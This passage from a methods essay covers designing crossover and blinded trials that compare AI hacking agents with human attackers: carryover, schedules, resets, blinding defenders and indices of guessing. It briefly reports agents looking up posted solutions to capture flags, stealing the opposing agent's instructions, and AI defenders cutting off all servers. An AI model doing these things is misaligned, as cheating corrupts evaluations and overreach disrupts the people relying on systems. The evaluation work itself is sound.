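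A parallel-group trial needs 2/(1 − *ρ*) times as many teams as a crossover to reach the same precision, where *ρ* is the correlation between a team's two scores. If *ρ* is 0.6, the ratio is five, so a parallel-group trial needs 100 teams to match a crossover with 20. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) gives the inverse ratio, with a crossover needing (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many participants as a parallel-group trial. Part of the difference arises because a crossover uses each team twice. If teams are easy to find but the number of runs is fixed, the ratio falls to 1/(1 − *ρ*), or 2.5 in this example.

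A value of 0.6 may be optimistic. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, estimated this share from 35 software engineering experiments and put the underlying value between 0.2 and 0.3. A parallel-group trial would then need only about two and a half to three times as many teams as a crossover. The three experiments that used two-person teams averaged 0.38. Kitchenham and colleagues suggest that limited training or toy tasks might explain the low values, and they advise training participants until their progress is clear before testing. For defenders, that could mean unscored practice runs against an attacker that isn't in the comparison. Much of the general practice and network learning that would otherwise shift later scores would then happen before scoring starts.

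Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and *ρ* is 0.6. With 20 teams, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the crossover and 14 for parallel groups, so only the crossover could reliably distinguish a 10-point lead from no lead. With eight teams, the number in the college final, even the crossover has a margin of about 12 points.

This precision can outweigh some bias. In the example with 20 teams, the crossover's 3-point bias and chance error together give it a typical error of 4.2 points, against 6.7 for the unbiased parallel-group estimate. The crossover has the smaller typical error until the trial has about 80 teams, because adding teams reduces chance error but not bias. However, its confidence interval doesn't account for the bias, so with 20 teams a nominal 95% interval would contain the true lead only about 84% of the time. If the two attackers were equally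 strong, the same carryover would still give the agent an average lead of 3 points.

### Schedules for three or more attackers

Three attackers can appear in six orders and four attackers in 24, so organisers with few teams can use only some of them. They can choose the orders with a Latin square, a table in which each attacker appears once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are teams and the columns are runs, every team faces every attacker, and every attacker appears equally often in each position.

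The orders ABC, BCA and CAB form a Latin square, but A comes immediately before B in two of them and never immediately before C. If A teaches defenders a lot, B gets all of the harm. A Williams design is a set of orders in which each attacker also comes immediately before every other attacker equally often. Three attackers need all six orders for this. Four need only four orders, one of which could look like this:

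| Team | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | Human | Human with agent | Agent B |
| 2 | Human | Agent B | Agent A | Human with agent |
| 3 | Agent B | Human with agent | Human | Agent A |
| 4 | Human with agent | Agent A | Agent B | Human |

Each of the 12 possible handovers, such as from Agent A to the human, happens exactly once. With eight teams, the organisers would use each order twice and assign teams to orders by lot. Balancing the handovers this way takes as many orders as there are attackers if that number is even, and generally twice as many if it is odd.

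Unequal carryover still occurs in a balanced schedule, but the balance lets the analysis estimate the carryover from each attacker and adjust for it, with some loss of precision. The usual adjustment covers only carryover from the previous run, which statisticians call first-order carryover. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page of course notes, defends this on the grounds that older effects are usually negligible if the most recent one is. That makes sense for a drug the body is clearing, but a defender in her fourth run may use something she learned in her first.

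A fifth run that repeats each team's fourth attacker would also directly measure what teams gain from having just met the same attacker. Team 1 would face Agent B again, and Team 2 would again face the human with an agent. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* notes that repeating the last period of a balanced design makes it "strongly balanced", which means that each treatment follows itself as often as it follows each of the others.

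Some attacks suit one network better than another, so organisers may want to rotate networks as well. Vegas and colleagues describe a schedule with two treatments and two test programs that carries over easily:

| Order | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent on network 1 | Human on network 2 |
| 2 | Human on network 1 | Agent on network 2 |
| 3 | Agent on network 2 | Human on network 1 |
| 4 | Human on network 2 | Agent on network 1 |

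Each attacker uses each network equally often in each position, so a harder network doesn't favour either attacker. Building these schedules by hand gets difficult as more conditions vary. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha provide an algorithm for software and security experiments with any number of factors, each with two to five settings.

Rotation does not protect against teams talking to each other. Vegas and colleagues list this among the risks of a gap between periods. If one team tells another that the agent always starts by listing user accounts, the second team's first run no longer shows how the agent does against new defenders. Organisers can reduce the risk by scheduling all the first runs at the same time, or at least by asking teams not to discuss their runs with each other until the trial ends.

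### Rest periods and memory

Medical researchers deal with carryover by scheduling a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, another page of the course notes, suggests at least five half-lives. The body clears half of the remaining drug in each half-life, so about 3% remains after five.

Memory fades much more slowly. In the activation formula of instance-based learning theory, a single experience contributes (*t* − *t′*)^(−*d*), where *t* − *t′* is its age. If *d* is 0.5, as in the file server example, this contribution halves each time the age quadruples. Compared with its value at one day old, the contribution falls to half by day 4 and an eighth by day 64, but takes more than a thousand days to fall to 3%. This formula may not describe a whole team's memory well, and a team also has written notes and saved detection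 rules, which don't fade.

Vegas and colleagues make the same point about software engineering, where participants cannot unlearn a technique. Even if they forget how to use it, they might still remember something useful. Shi and Ye describe a related problem in medicine, which they call behavioural carryover. In an HIV prevention trial, participants used either a monthly vaginal ring or a daily pill. Someone who got used to the ring might find the pill more of a burden afterwards, and waiting for the drug to leave her body would not change that.

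Even in experiments where a break could work, researchers may not know how long it should be. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes two crossover experiments that left 30 minutes between a noisy period and a quiet one, and acknowledges that the required length is usually unknown beforehand. Thirty minutes may well be enough to recover from noise, but a defender will still remember how an intruder behaved.

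Rest still helps with tiredness, particularly after an eight-hour run. But during a break of several months, staff leave, monitoring tools change, and the agent's developer may retire the model. The organisers would then be comparing runs that differ in more than the attacker.

### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

For many years, the standard advice was to test for carryover first. Researchers used both periods if the test found no carryover, and otherwise used only the first, which no earlier treatment could have affected. Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this two-stage procedure is unreliable. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, found it still in use more than 30 years later and again called it unacceptable.

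One problem with the test is that it rarely detects carryover. It adds each team's two scores and compares the sums between the two orders. In the example, the sums are 60 + 36 = 96 with the agent first and 50 + 52 = 102 with the human first. But the sums include differences in skill between teams, which the crossover was supposed to remove. With 20 teams and the same variation as before, the standard error of this comparison is 12 points, twice the 6-point difference the test needs to detect. Even at the lenient 10% significance level that researchers often use for this test, it would detect the carryover only about 14% of the time. In the nicardipine trial, where Bland thinks carryover is obvious from the numbers, the test gives p = .55.

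A large sample doesn't necessarily solve this. Liu and Zhang took a survey experiment with about 450 respondents, in which question wording changed answers by 0.28 points on a three-point scale. They subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the questions in one order. The test still found no significant carryover, so the two-stage procedure would have used the distorted data.

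The other problem is that the procedure tends to choose the first runs when they are most misleading. Suppose there is no carryover and the attackers are equally strong, but by chance the weaker teams meet the agent first. Both attackers score higher against these teams, so the sums differ between the orders and the test falsely detects carryover. The researchers then analyze only the first runs, where the agent looks stronger than the human because it faced the weaker teams.

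If *ρ* is 0.6 and there is neither carryover nor a true lead, about 40% of the trials that fail a carryover test at the 10% level will find a "significant" lead in the first runs. Across all trials, including those that pass, the procedure finds a false lead about 8.5% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%. Liu and Zhang show that, if carryover is equal, the procedure's confidence intervals contain the true effect less often than their nominal rate whenever using both periods is more precise than using the first alone, which is when a crossover is most worth doing.

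Adding carryover to the statistical model doesn't fix a two-run trial either. Vegas and colleagues explain that the data can't separate carryover from a difference between the two groups of teams, or from an attacker's effect that changes between runs for some other reason. With a free carryover term, the model estimates the lead from the first runs alone. The term is more useful in longer or strongly balanced schedules. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, a follow-up with the same main title, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments whose papers cited the earlier guidelines and found that only about 3% modelled carryover.

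It is better to choose the analysis before the trial and then report how much carryover would change the conclusion. Suppose the 20-team crossover finds a lead of 13 points with a margin of error of 6. The bias is half the difference in carryover, so a difference of 26 points would reduce the estimate to zero, and one of about 14 would bring zero within the margin of error. Readers can then judge whether facing the agent first could plausibly have helped defenders against the human by 14 points more than facing the human first helped them against the agent. Liu and Zhang applied this kind of analysis to published crossover experiments and found that many of the conclusions still held under plausible carryover.

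### Ways to avoid carryover or measure it

The safest estimate of the lead uses only each team's first run. It is unbiased whatever the defenders learn afterwards, but it is only as precise as a parallel-group trial. Organisers who choose it in advance can still use the later runs to study learning. Using a new team for every run also prevents bias from learning, and it lets all 40 runs count towards the main comparison, instead of only 20 when 20 teams return for a second run.

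Changing the network between runs removes the advantage defenders gained from learning the old one, which may explain the 6 points in the example. Defenders still carry over general practice and knowledge of an attacker's habits. The new network also needs to be about as difficult as the old one, or the organisers have to rotate the networks so that each attacker is tested on both.

Another option is to give some teams the same attacker twice. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment that used all four possible orders of two treatments to measure how much participants learned from each. Applied to the example, with invented figures for the last two orders, it might give these scores:

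| Order | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then human | 60 | 36 |
| Human, then agent | 50 | 52 |
| Agent, then agent | 60 | 34 |
| Human, then human | 50 | 32 |

In a second run, the agent scores 52 against teams that first faced the human and 34 against teams that first faced the agent. Experience with the agent therefore lowers the agent's score by 18 points, but lowers the human's by only 6. If those 6 points come from lessons that work equally well against both attackers, the other 12 come from learning specific to the agent.

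Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* calls this situation "complex carryover", where the effect of an earlier treatment depends on which treatment comes next. With two attackers, it requires four carryover terms instead of two. A schedule where no defender meets the same attacker twice can't estimate all four, so it can't show how well defenders do against an agent they know. In these scores, the agent's lead also shrinks from 10 points against new defenders to 2 points (34 against 32) when each attacker returns to a team that knows it. Neither figure is more correct, because they measure different things.

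Adding the repeated orders means that only half of the teams meet both attackers, which makes the within-team comparison less precise. Every team's first run still contributes to the comparison between attackers, so an organiser who cares mainly about first encounters loses nothing by adding them.

### Resetting the attacker and the network

A crossover compares attackers fairly only if each attacker is the same in every run. Restarting the agent with an empty conversation doesn't ensure this, because the agent may have left information in several other places during earlier runs.

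| What to reset or fix | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model, harness and settings | An update changes the attacker halfway through the trial |
| The agent's notes and long-term memory | The agent starts with the passwords or route from an earlier run |
| The machine it attacks from | Downloaded tools and stolen login details are still there |
| Its network addresses and domain names | Defenders block an old address without having to recognise any behaviour |
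| Passwords and hidden targets on the range | Anyone who saw them in an earlier run can reuse them |
| Internet access | The agent finds a published solution |
| Instructions from its operator | An experienced operator gives better help in later runs |

Published solutions can invalidate a run. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial practice network, but had looked up solutions other people had posted online. The researchers invalidated the run and could verify only 14 of the flags. In a repeated trial, an agent with internet access might also find what defenders or organisers wrote about its earlier runs.

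Operators need a fixed rule for intervening. Agents in the same experiments sometimes paused during long sessions to wait for instructions, and the operator replied only with "continue". Suggesting where to look next would have made the operator a participant in the attack.

Technical failures are harder to handle when the defenders are people. Eight of ten runs with one model on the commercial network ended early because of dropped connections and similar faults. Researchers can restart a test that has no defenders, but in a crossover the defenders may already have watched the agent for two hours, so the repeated run is no longer a first encounter. Organisers should decide beforehand whether to bring in a replacement team or count the run as incomplete, and should not record the failure as a success for the defenders.

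Human attackers can't be reset. They remember the network and which defences worked, and may do better in their second run for the same reasons that defenders do. The period effect would then differ between the human and the agent, and this difference would appear as carryover in the crossover formula. Using a new human attacker for every run avoids this but adds differences in skill. If the organisers have to reuse people, they should rotate them so that each one attacks in early and late runs equally often, and change the network's passwords and layout between runs.

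### AI defenders with erasable memory

Restarting AI defenders from the same state before every run removes practice effects and carryover, provided the reset covers their notes, detection rules and changes to the network as well as their conversation. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also keeps attacker and defender on separate machines with separate files, because the experiments had shown that an agent could steal the other side's instructions.

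Researchers can also vary memory. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform on which AI attackers try to get a chatbot to misbehave or leak secrets while AI defenders try to stop them. Neither side needs its own memory, because an optional feature summarises earlier rounds and passes on hints. Researchers could run the same contest with and without this feature and treat the difference as the effect of learning. A similar option on a cyber range would let them estimate how much an agent's past behaviour can help a defender who uses it well. The platform can also carry a short conversation history between rounds, which researchers would have to clear if they wanted independent rounds.

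These measurements may be a poor guide to how human teams perform. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent took 20 of 30 flags on a simulated company network with no defender, and none when AI defenders controlled every machine. But the defenders did this by blocking incoming connections by default across the network, which made every server unreachable. The range had no employees who needed those servers, whereas a human team that did the same at a working company would have stopped its business.

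AI defenders are more useful for preparing a trial than for replacing the people in it. Organisers can run the full schedule with AI defenders to check whether the networks are equally hard, whether the attacking agent starts from the same state each time, and how much its score varies by chance. They can then reserve their few human teams for questions that require people, such as how quickly defenders learn.

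### Measuring learning for its own sake

Learning is arguably part of what a trial should measure, though all of these methods treat it as a nuisance. Thousands of attackers can use the same public model, so a defender who faces it this month will probably face it again. If defenders can contain it reliably after two encounters, its long-term danger is lower than its first-encounter score suggests, and a trial that removed all learning would not show this.

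The objection is right about agents that stay in use for a long time, but first encounters are still just as important. An organisation may suffer most of the damage the first time, and a government assessing a new model has to decide before anyone has had a chance to learn. Learning is also easier in a trial than in practice, because defenders meet a frozen agent several times within days, often with a debrief after each run. In practice, attackers put the same model into different harnesses, and the performance of the browsing classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested fell to roughly the level of guessing after such a change. People might cope better, but a learning curve from a frozen agent is probably closer to the best case for defenders than to the normal one. Changing the harness for the last run would show how much of the defenders' improvement carries over to a new harness.

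Organisers can serve both purposes by making the first runs their main result and reporting the later ones as a learning curve. A simple curve has three numbers:

$$E_n = P + (F - P)\,r^{\,n-1}$$

*E_n* is the agent's expected score in a team's *n*-th run against it. *F* is the expected score in the first run, and *P* is the level at which the scores settle. The rate *r* is the share of the gap between the score and *P* that remains after each further run, so a smaller *r* means faster learning. If *F* is 60, *P* is 20 and *r* is 0.5, the expected scores in the first five runs are 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. The average is 50 over two runs but 35.5 over five, although neither the agent nor the defenders' ability to learn has changed. A report should therefore give the curve and its uncertainty instead of one average over all runs.

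Some of the fall in an agent's score over repeated runs comes from the defenders' practice and knowledge of the network. To measure how much, researchers can have a second group of teams do the same number of runs on the same network, but face the agent only in the last run and other attackers before that. Suppose the agent's score falls from 60 to 22.5 over five runs against the first group, but is 40 in the second group's fifth run. Then 17.5 points of the 37.5-point fall come from the first group's earlier runs against this particular agent.

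The average curve can also hide how teams learn. Suppose the agent scores 60 against each of four teams until one of the team's analysts spots its signature, and 20 after that. If the teams spot it in time for the second, third, fourth and fifth runs respectively, the average scores over the five runs are 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. The average falls steadily even though each team improved in a single jump. A bank that wanted to know how many drills its staff need would learn more from each team's own curve, or from the number of runs each team took to first contain the agent.

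Each point on the curve should also come with the reason the run ended. In one 30-round contest, Shen and colleagues found that a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect record without blocking anything, because the chatbot itself had refused every attack. An agent on a cyber range can likewise get stuck or run out of budget while the defenders do nothing useful. If that happens more often in later runs, the curve will fall even if the defenders have learned nothing.

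## Blinding defenders to the attacker's type and checking that it held

A balanced schedule gives each attacker the same mix of new and practised defenders, but it doesn't control what the defenders believe about who is attacking. If they work out which runs come from the AI agent, they may defend differently in those runs, and changing the order of the runs won't cancel the difference. Organisers can try to prevent this by blinding the defenders, and others in the trial, to the attacker's type.

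### Who can be blinded

Medical researchers have the most experience with blinding, but they often don't make clear who was blinded. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, cite a sample of 200 trials in which "double blind" covered up to 18 combinations of people. A report on a cyber trial should state who did not know the attacker's type.

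| People who don't know the type | Bias this prevents |
|---|---|
| Defenders | They prepare for an AI, or for a person, instead of responding to what they see |
| Referees, who enforce the rules during a run | They give one attacker more leeway or let a hint slip to the defenders |
| Scorers | They give one attacker the benefit of the doubt on a half-finished milestone |
| Analysts | They drop an awkward run, or choose a statistical test, after seeing which attacker it favours |

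Defenders are the hardest to blind because they watch the attacker for hours. Scorers and analysts are easier, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, notes that researchers can often blind the people who assess outcomes even when they can't blind patients or doctors. Blinding scorers helps more when scoring takes judgement. Checking whether the attacker stole a file takes little, but marking how well a team reconstructed an attack, as the Standoff organisers did, leaves plenty of room for bias.

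A few people have to know the attacker's type, including the agent's operator, the human attackers and someone with the authority to stop a run that threatens real systems.

### The briefing, the network and the key

In a blinded trial, every team gets the same briefing, which says, for example, that the attacker may be a person, an AI agent or a person working with one. Leaving this out would not be neutral in practice, because a team invited by an AI testing institute would probably assume it was facing an AI.

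The AI agent and the human attackers start from the same machine, with the same network addresses, login and tools. If the agent connected from one range of addresses and the people from another, defenders could tell them apart before seeing any attack. Both also have the same off-limits systems, working hours and run length. An agent can work through lunch and people usually don't, so the simplest solution is to pause the run for everyone during breaks.

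A machine named "agent-01" or a support ticket about model credits would reveal the attacker's type, so someone who isn't defending or scoring should search the logs and forms for such labels beforehand. This applies only to labels the organisers created. If the agent types a model's name into a login page, the name should stay, because it is part of the agent's behaviour and editing it out of live traffic would change the attack.

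Each run needs its own random code. If the organisers called the agent "Attacker K" throughout, a scorer who identified it once would know its type in every other run. As few people as possible should hold the key that links codes to attackers. In the trial of laser treatment for nerve pain reported in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, one employee held the key until the final analysis was complete. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, gives an example in which the statisticians work with coded groups without knowing which treatment each received.

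Staff who know the key also need to stay away from those who don't. The epilepsy trial in *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))* keeps its outcome data in a separate database from its course attendance records, and if a researcher finds out a patient's group, a different researcher does the next assessment. In a cyber trial, the engineers who restart the agent should have no contact with defenders or scorers, and a referee who learns the attacker's type should hand the team's remaining runs to a colleague.

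Technical faults are harder to disguise. When an agent loses its connection to the model, the attack stops suddenly, and a defender who has seen this twice may well guess why. *CONSORT 2025* mentions sham test results as a way to keep patients blinded during a long trial. Organisers could similarly schedule short random pauses in every run, including those with human attackers.

### Covert tests and undisclosed hacking groups

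Security testers have long kept information from defenders, though usually not the attacker's type. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes covert tests, which upper management has approved but IT staff don't know about. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure staff don't respond before checking whether the attack is real. NIST considers covert tests a better guide to everyday security than announced ones, because administrators won't have "heightened awareness".

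Staff in these tests know even less than those in a blinded trial, because they don't know a test is taking place. These tests most closely resemble a first attack on an unwarned organisation. But they are hard to repeat, because staff who have been through one may suspect that the next strange alert is another test. They also take place on a working network, where an AI agent that strayed from its targets could do real damage.

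MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has hidden the attacker's identity from defenders who knew they were being tested. MITRE (2022) describes an evaluation of 16 security service providers in which its testers imitated OilRig, a hacking group aligned with the Iranian government. MITRE's earlier evaluations of security products were open-book. According to Dark Reading's *MITRE Engenuity Announces ATT&CK® Evaluations Call for Participation for Managed Services*, MITRE chose that format to remove the human element, but kept the adversary secret in the new evaluation because it focused on the people.

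During the first of the attack's ten steps, analysts at Red Canary, one of the participants, began to suspect that the undisclosed group being imitated was OilRig (Donohue, 2022, *Crude OilRig*). A malicious program had the same name as one OilRig had reportedly used before, and it arrived through a web address that alluded to a Persian poem. The analysts also knew that MITRE had previously imitated well-known groups. About six hours after the first download, a password-stealing program associated with OilRig made them almost certain, with seven steps still to come.

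Donohue admits that the identification would have been less certain in a real attack, where other groups could have used the same tools. The organiser's reputation was also a clue. We can't tell whether recognising OilRig helped Red Canary, which detected 82.9% of the attack's smaller steps, because nobody compared it with an equally good team that hadn't guessed. The evaluation also required participants to switch off their preventive controls. MITRE's second round imitated two groups and tested 11 providers. Sophos, which took part, notes that this round didn't assess blocking or response either. The results therefore can't show how knowing an attacker's identity changes what defenders do to stop an attack.

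*AEGIS* describes an exercise, CIDEX 2025, that came closer to comparing human and AI attacks. Six defender teams each faced two scenarios written by people and one generated by AI, then rated how believable the scenarios were. The researchers wanted to know whether AI scenarios could replace human ones in training. Believability ratings don't show whether defenders could tell which scenario was AI-generated, so a blinded trial would also have to ask them to guess.

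### AlphaStar's anonymous games

The most detailed precedent for hiding an AI opponent is DeepMind's 2019 test of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, against people on Battle.net, the game's online service. In a notice titled *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, invited players to opt in to possible games against AlphaStar but did not reveal when or how often it would play. Blizzard said DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies.

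In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that the service's normal matchmaking chose AlphaStar's opponents. AlphaStar played from anonymous accounts and received no information about whom it was facing. The researchers tested three versions from different stages of training.

Players identified AlphaStar's accounts during the second test. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period. They then saw actions in recordings of those games that would be extremely difficult for a person. Vinyals and colleagues stopped the test because players had broken the anonymity after 50 games, although AlphaStar's rating was still rising. For the final version, DeepMind used several accounts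 and switched between them regularly.

The matching game counts were a clue that came from the schedule rather than from AlphaStar's play. Scheduling could also reveal the attacker's type in a cyber trial if one attacker were available at any hour and never needed to postpone a run.

The AlphaStar study also shows why it matters to state who was blinded. The study's *Reporting Summary* (Vinyals, 2019) states that the authors were blind to group allocation and notes that the matchmaking system chose the opponents. That prevents researchers from picking easy opponents, but it is a different safeguard from hiding AlphaStar's identity from the players. The researchers do not report asking opponents whether they thought they had played an AI, so we don't know how many guessed during a game.

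### Slowing the agent down

Hiding accounts and addresses does little to disguise an AI agent that works on ten machines at once and responds to every error within a second. The organisers can slow the agent to a human pace, but its speed is part of the ability they want to test.

Suppose an agent needs 300 commands to reach the payroll database. At ten commands a minute it gets there in half an hour, and at one a minute it takes five hours. If the defenders need 90 minutes to find the intruder and cut it off, the fast agent succeeds and the slow one fails, even though both make the same decisions. An agent can also gain speed by working in parallel. Five copies, each at a human pace, do five people's work, so a cap on command rate has to apply to all the copies together.

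DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on which of the game's three races it played, compared with 234 to 317 for people. The limit made sense for DeepMind, which wanted to know whether AlphaStar could win through better decisions rather than faster actions, but an organisation under attack has no reason to ignore an intruder's speed.

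A cap can also change an attacker's strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, said that before the limits AlphaStar often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that afterwards it played more varied strategies. In separate experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that tighter caps significantly reduced performance, and that looser caps also reduced it, possibly because AlphaStar then spent more of its training on fine control. A hacking agent first capped on the day of the trial may perform worse than one that had learned to work within the cap.

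Nor is a cap sure to hide the agent. Players spotted AlphaStar even though it acted more slowly than people on average, and classifiers can learn to recognise browsing agents despite random delays. Organisers have three main options:

| Version of the test | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed run | What the agent can do as a real attacker would use it | How much of the score comes from defenders recognising an AI |
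| Run at a human pace | How good the agent's decisions are | How much harm its speed would add |
| Blinded review of recorded logs | How scorers rate an attack whose type they don't know | What defenders would have done without knowing the type |

For a blinded review, the organisers record a full-speed run, remove their own labels and stretch or delete the timestamps. Independent analysts then score the attack and guess its type, and a program can calculate response times from the original records. Webster and colleagues describe a similar method in medicine, where a professional watches a video of a procedure and guesses which treatment the patient received. A blinded review can't blind the original defenders, whose decisions may already reflect a belief that they faced an AI.

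A log review is also an easy way to test the blinding before the main trial. If analysts can almost always identify the agent from the logs of a practice run, live defenders might too, and organisers shouldn't rely on the blinding.

The full-speed run should be the main result when the goal is to estimate what an agent could do to a real organisation. Comparing it with a paced run doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the full-speed agent is also easier to recognise as an AI. Organisers could isolate that effect better by truthfully telling a separate set of teams that they face an AI, then randomly assigning each team the fast or the slow version. Both groups would then have much the same belief about the attacker's type, so most of the difference in scores would come from speed.

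Researchers could also tell both human and AI attackers to avoid detection and let them choose their own pace. NIST notes that human testers slow their scans in covert tests to escape notice. An agent that does the same shows a skill the trial should measure.

### Asking defenders for a guess

Organisers can check whether blinding worked by asking defenders to guess the attacker's type, say how confident they are and give a reason. *Study Protocol- Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)* describes a plan to ask patients the same questions about their treatment at two weeks, five weeks and three months. The trial's statistician monitors the guesses as the trial runs to catch any systematic problem with the blinding.

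Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, tested whether it matters when participants are asked to guess their treatment. The women in their study were trying to conceive and had either a procedure that scratches the lining of the womb or a sham version. The researchers randomly assigned some women to guess soon after the procedure and others to guess three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

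Scratching had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but the outcome seems to have influenced the late guesses. Among the women who had conceived, all nine in the scratching group and five of the eight in the sham group guessed that they had received the real procedure. The numbers are small, and the early and late guesses were similar overall. Of the 113 women who answered both times, 75% gave the same answer.

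Defenders who have just lost badly might decide that they must have faced an AI. An early guess, perhaps an hour after the first confirmed alert, is less affected by the outcome. Defenders should guess again after the run but before they learn the score, though they will usually know how the run went. Comparing the two guesses can show whether they recognised the agent in time to act on it.

Asking defenders to guess the attacker's type may make them look for signs of an AI. Organisers can limit this by asking only a randomly chosen half of the teams early, and by mixing the question with others, such as how many attackers there were and how skilled they seemed. Each defender should answer in writing before discussing it with teammates.

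A "don't know" answer is hard to interpret. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, found that 29% of patients at one hospital in a trial answered "don't know", compared with 72% at another. They think the difference comes from how staff interacted with the patients, and recommend removing the option. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial with 26 patients that collected both "don't know" answers and forced guesses. Replacing each "don't know" with the forced guess raised the measure of unblinding from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Organisers of attack runs could let defenders answer "don't know" and then ask which attacker type they would choose if they had to, as long as they report both answers.

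### Bang's index and a habit of answering "AI"

The figures from the surgical trial are values of Bang's index, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

$$\text{Bang's index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all respondents}}$$

"Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and incorrect guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong. In this invented trial, 20 defenders face an AI agent and 20 face a human attacker:

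| Actual attacker | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 12 | 4 | 4 | (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4 |
| Human | 10 | 6 | 4 | (6 − 10)/20 = −0.2 |

*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* classifies a group as unblinded if its index is 0.2 or more, and as guessing the opposite if it is −0.2 or less. By that standard, the defenders who faced the agent recognised it as an AI, and those who faced a human mistook the human for one. But both groups tended to answer "AI" whoever was attacking. Half of the defenders who faced a human gave that answer, compared with 60% of those who faced the agent.

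The two values can be split into recognition and habit. Recognition, or how far the guesses depended on the real attacker, is half their sum, (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Habit, or the general preference for answering "AI", is half their difference, (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The first group's index is 0.1 + 0.3 and the second's is 0.1 − 0.3, so habit accounts for three quarters of the first group's seemingly worrying 0.4.

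Petroff and colleagues propose an index that removes the effect of the habit by taking the share of one group that guesses "AI" minus the share of the other group that does. If we divide the "don't know" answers equally between the two guesses, as they suggest for data of this kind, the result is 14/20 − 12/20 = 0.1. Their method gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.36, so a trial of this size can't rule out either perfect blinding or a serious failure. If the 20 defenders in each group had worked in four teams of five, the uncertainty would be even larger, because teammates see the same evidence and influence each other.

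The same pattern appeared in a real acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss. Of the 44 patients who received acupuncture, 33 thought they had, as did 36 of the 45 who received a sham treatment. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, even though the guesses hardly depended on the treatment. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* calls this pattern "wishful thinking", since patients hope for the real treatment. Defenders probably don't hope to face an AI, but they may expect to if they know who is running the trial.

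An older measure, James's index, combines both groups in one number and gives more weight to "don't know". Petroff and colleagues show that the index is 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, but also if half the participants guess correctly and the rest answer "don't know". For a cyber trial, the full table of guesses is more informative than any of these indices alone.

### Analysing a trial after blinding fails

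If many defenders guess the attacker's type correctly, comparing their results with those of defenders who guessed wrong doesn't show how recognising the attacker affected the score, because good defenders are more likely both to find the evidence that reveals an AI and to stop the attack.

Suppose 100 teams face the same AI agent, and their beliefs about its type don't affect how they defend. The 50 strong teams recognise it as an AI 80% of the time and contain it 80% of the time. The 50 weak teams recognise it 40% of the time and contain it 20% of the time. Within each group, recognition and containment are unrelated.

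| Guess | Strong teams | Weak teams | Attacks contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Incorrect | 10 | 30 | 14 of 40 (35%) |

In this example, recognising the AI appears to improve containment by 25 percentage points but actually had no effect. Removing the teams that guessed correctly would also mislead, because mostly weak teams would remain and the agent would look stronger than it is.

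Webster and colleagues give a medical example in which sorting by guesses seemed to help. In a trial of vitamin C for colds, the tablets tasted sour and the placebo sweet, so some participants could tell which they had. The vitamin seemed to work overall but showed no benefit among those who remained blinded. Given the taste, expectations plausibly produced the apparent benefit. But people whose colds were short may also have inferred that they had taken the vitamin, which would create a similar pattern.

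The main analysis should therefore keep every team in the group to which the organisers assigned it. They can then calculate how much the defenders' beliefs might have changed the comparison:

$$\text{observed lead} = (A - H) + a\,B_A - h\,B_H$$

*A* and *H* are the success rates of the agent and the human attacker against defenders who believe they face a human. *a* and *h* are the shares of defenders who believe they face an AI in the agent's runs and in the human's runs. *B_A* and *B_H* are the changes this belief causes in the agent's and the human's success rates.

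Suppose *A* is 60% and *H* is 50%, so the agent leads by 10 points when everyone expects a human. Suppose also that *B_A* is −12 points and *B_H* is 8 points. With the guesses from the Bang example, *a* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.6. The observed lead is then 10 − 8.4 − 4.8 = −3.2 points, so the agent looks weaker than the human.

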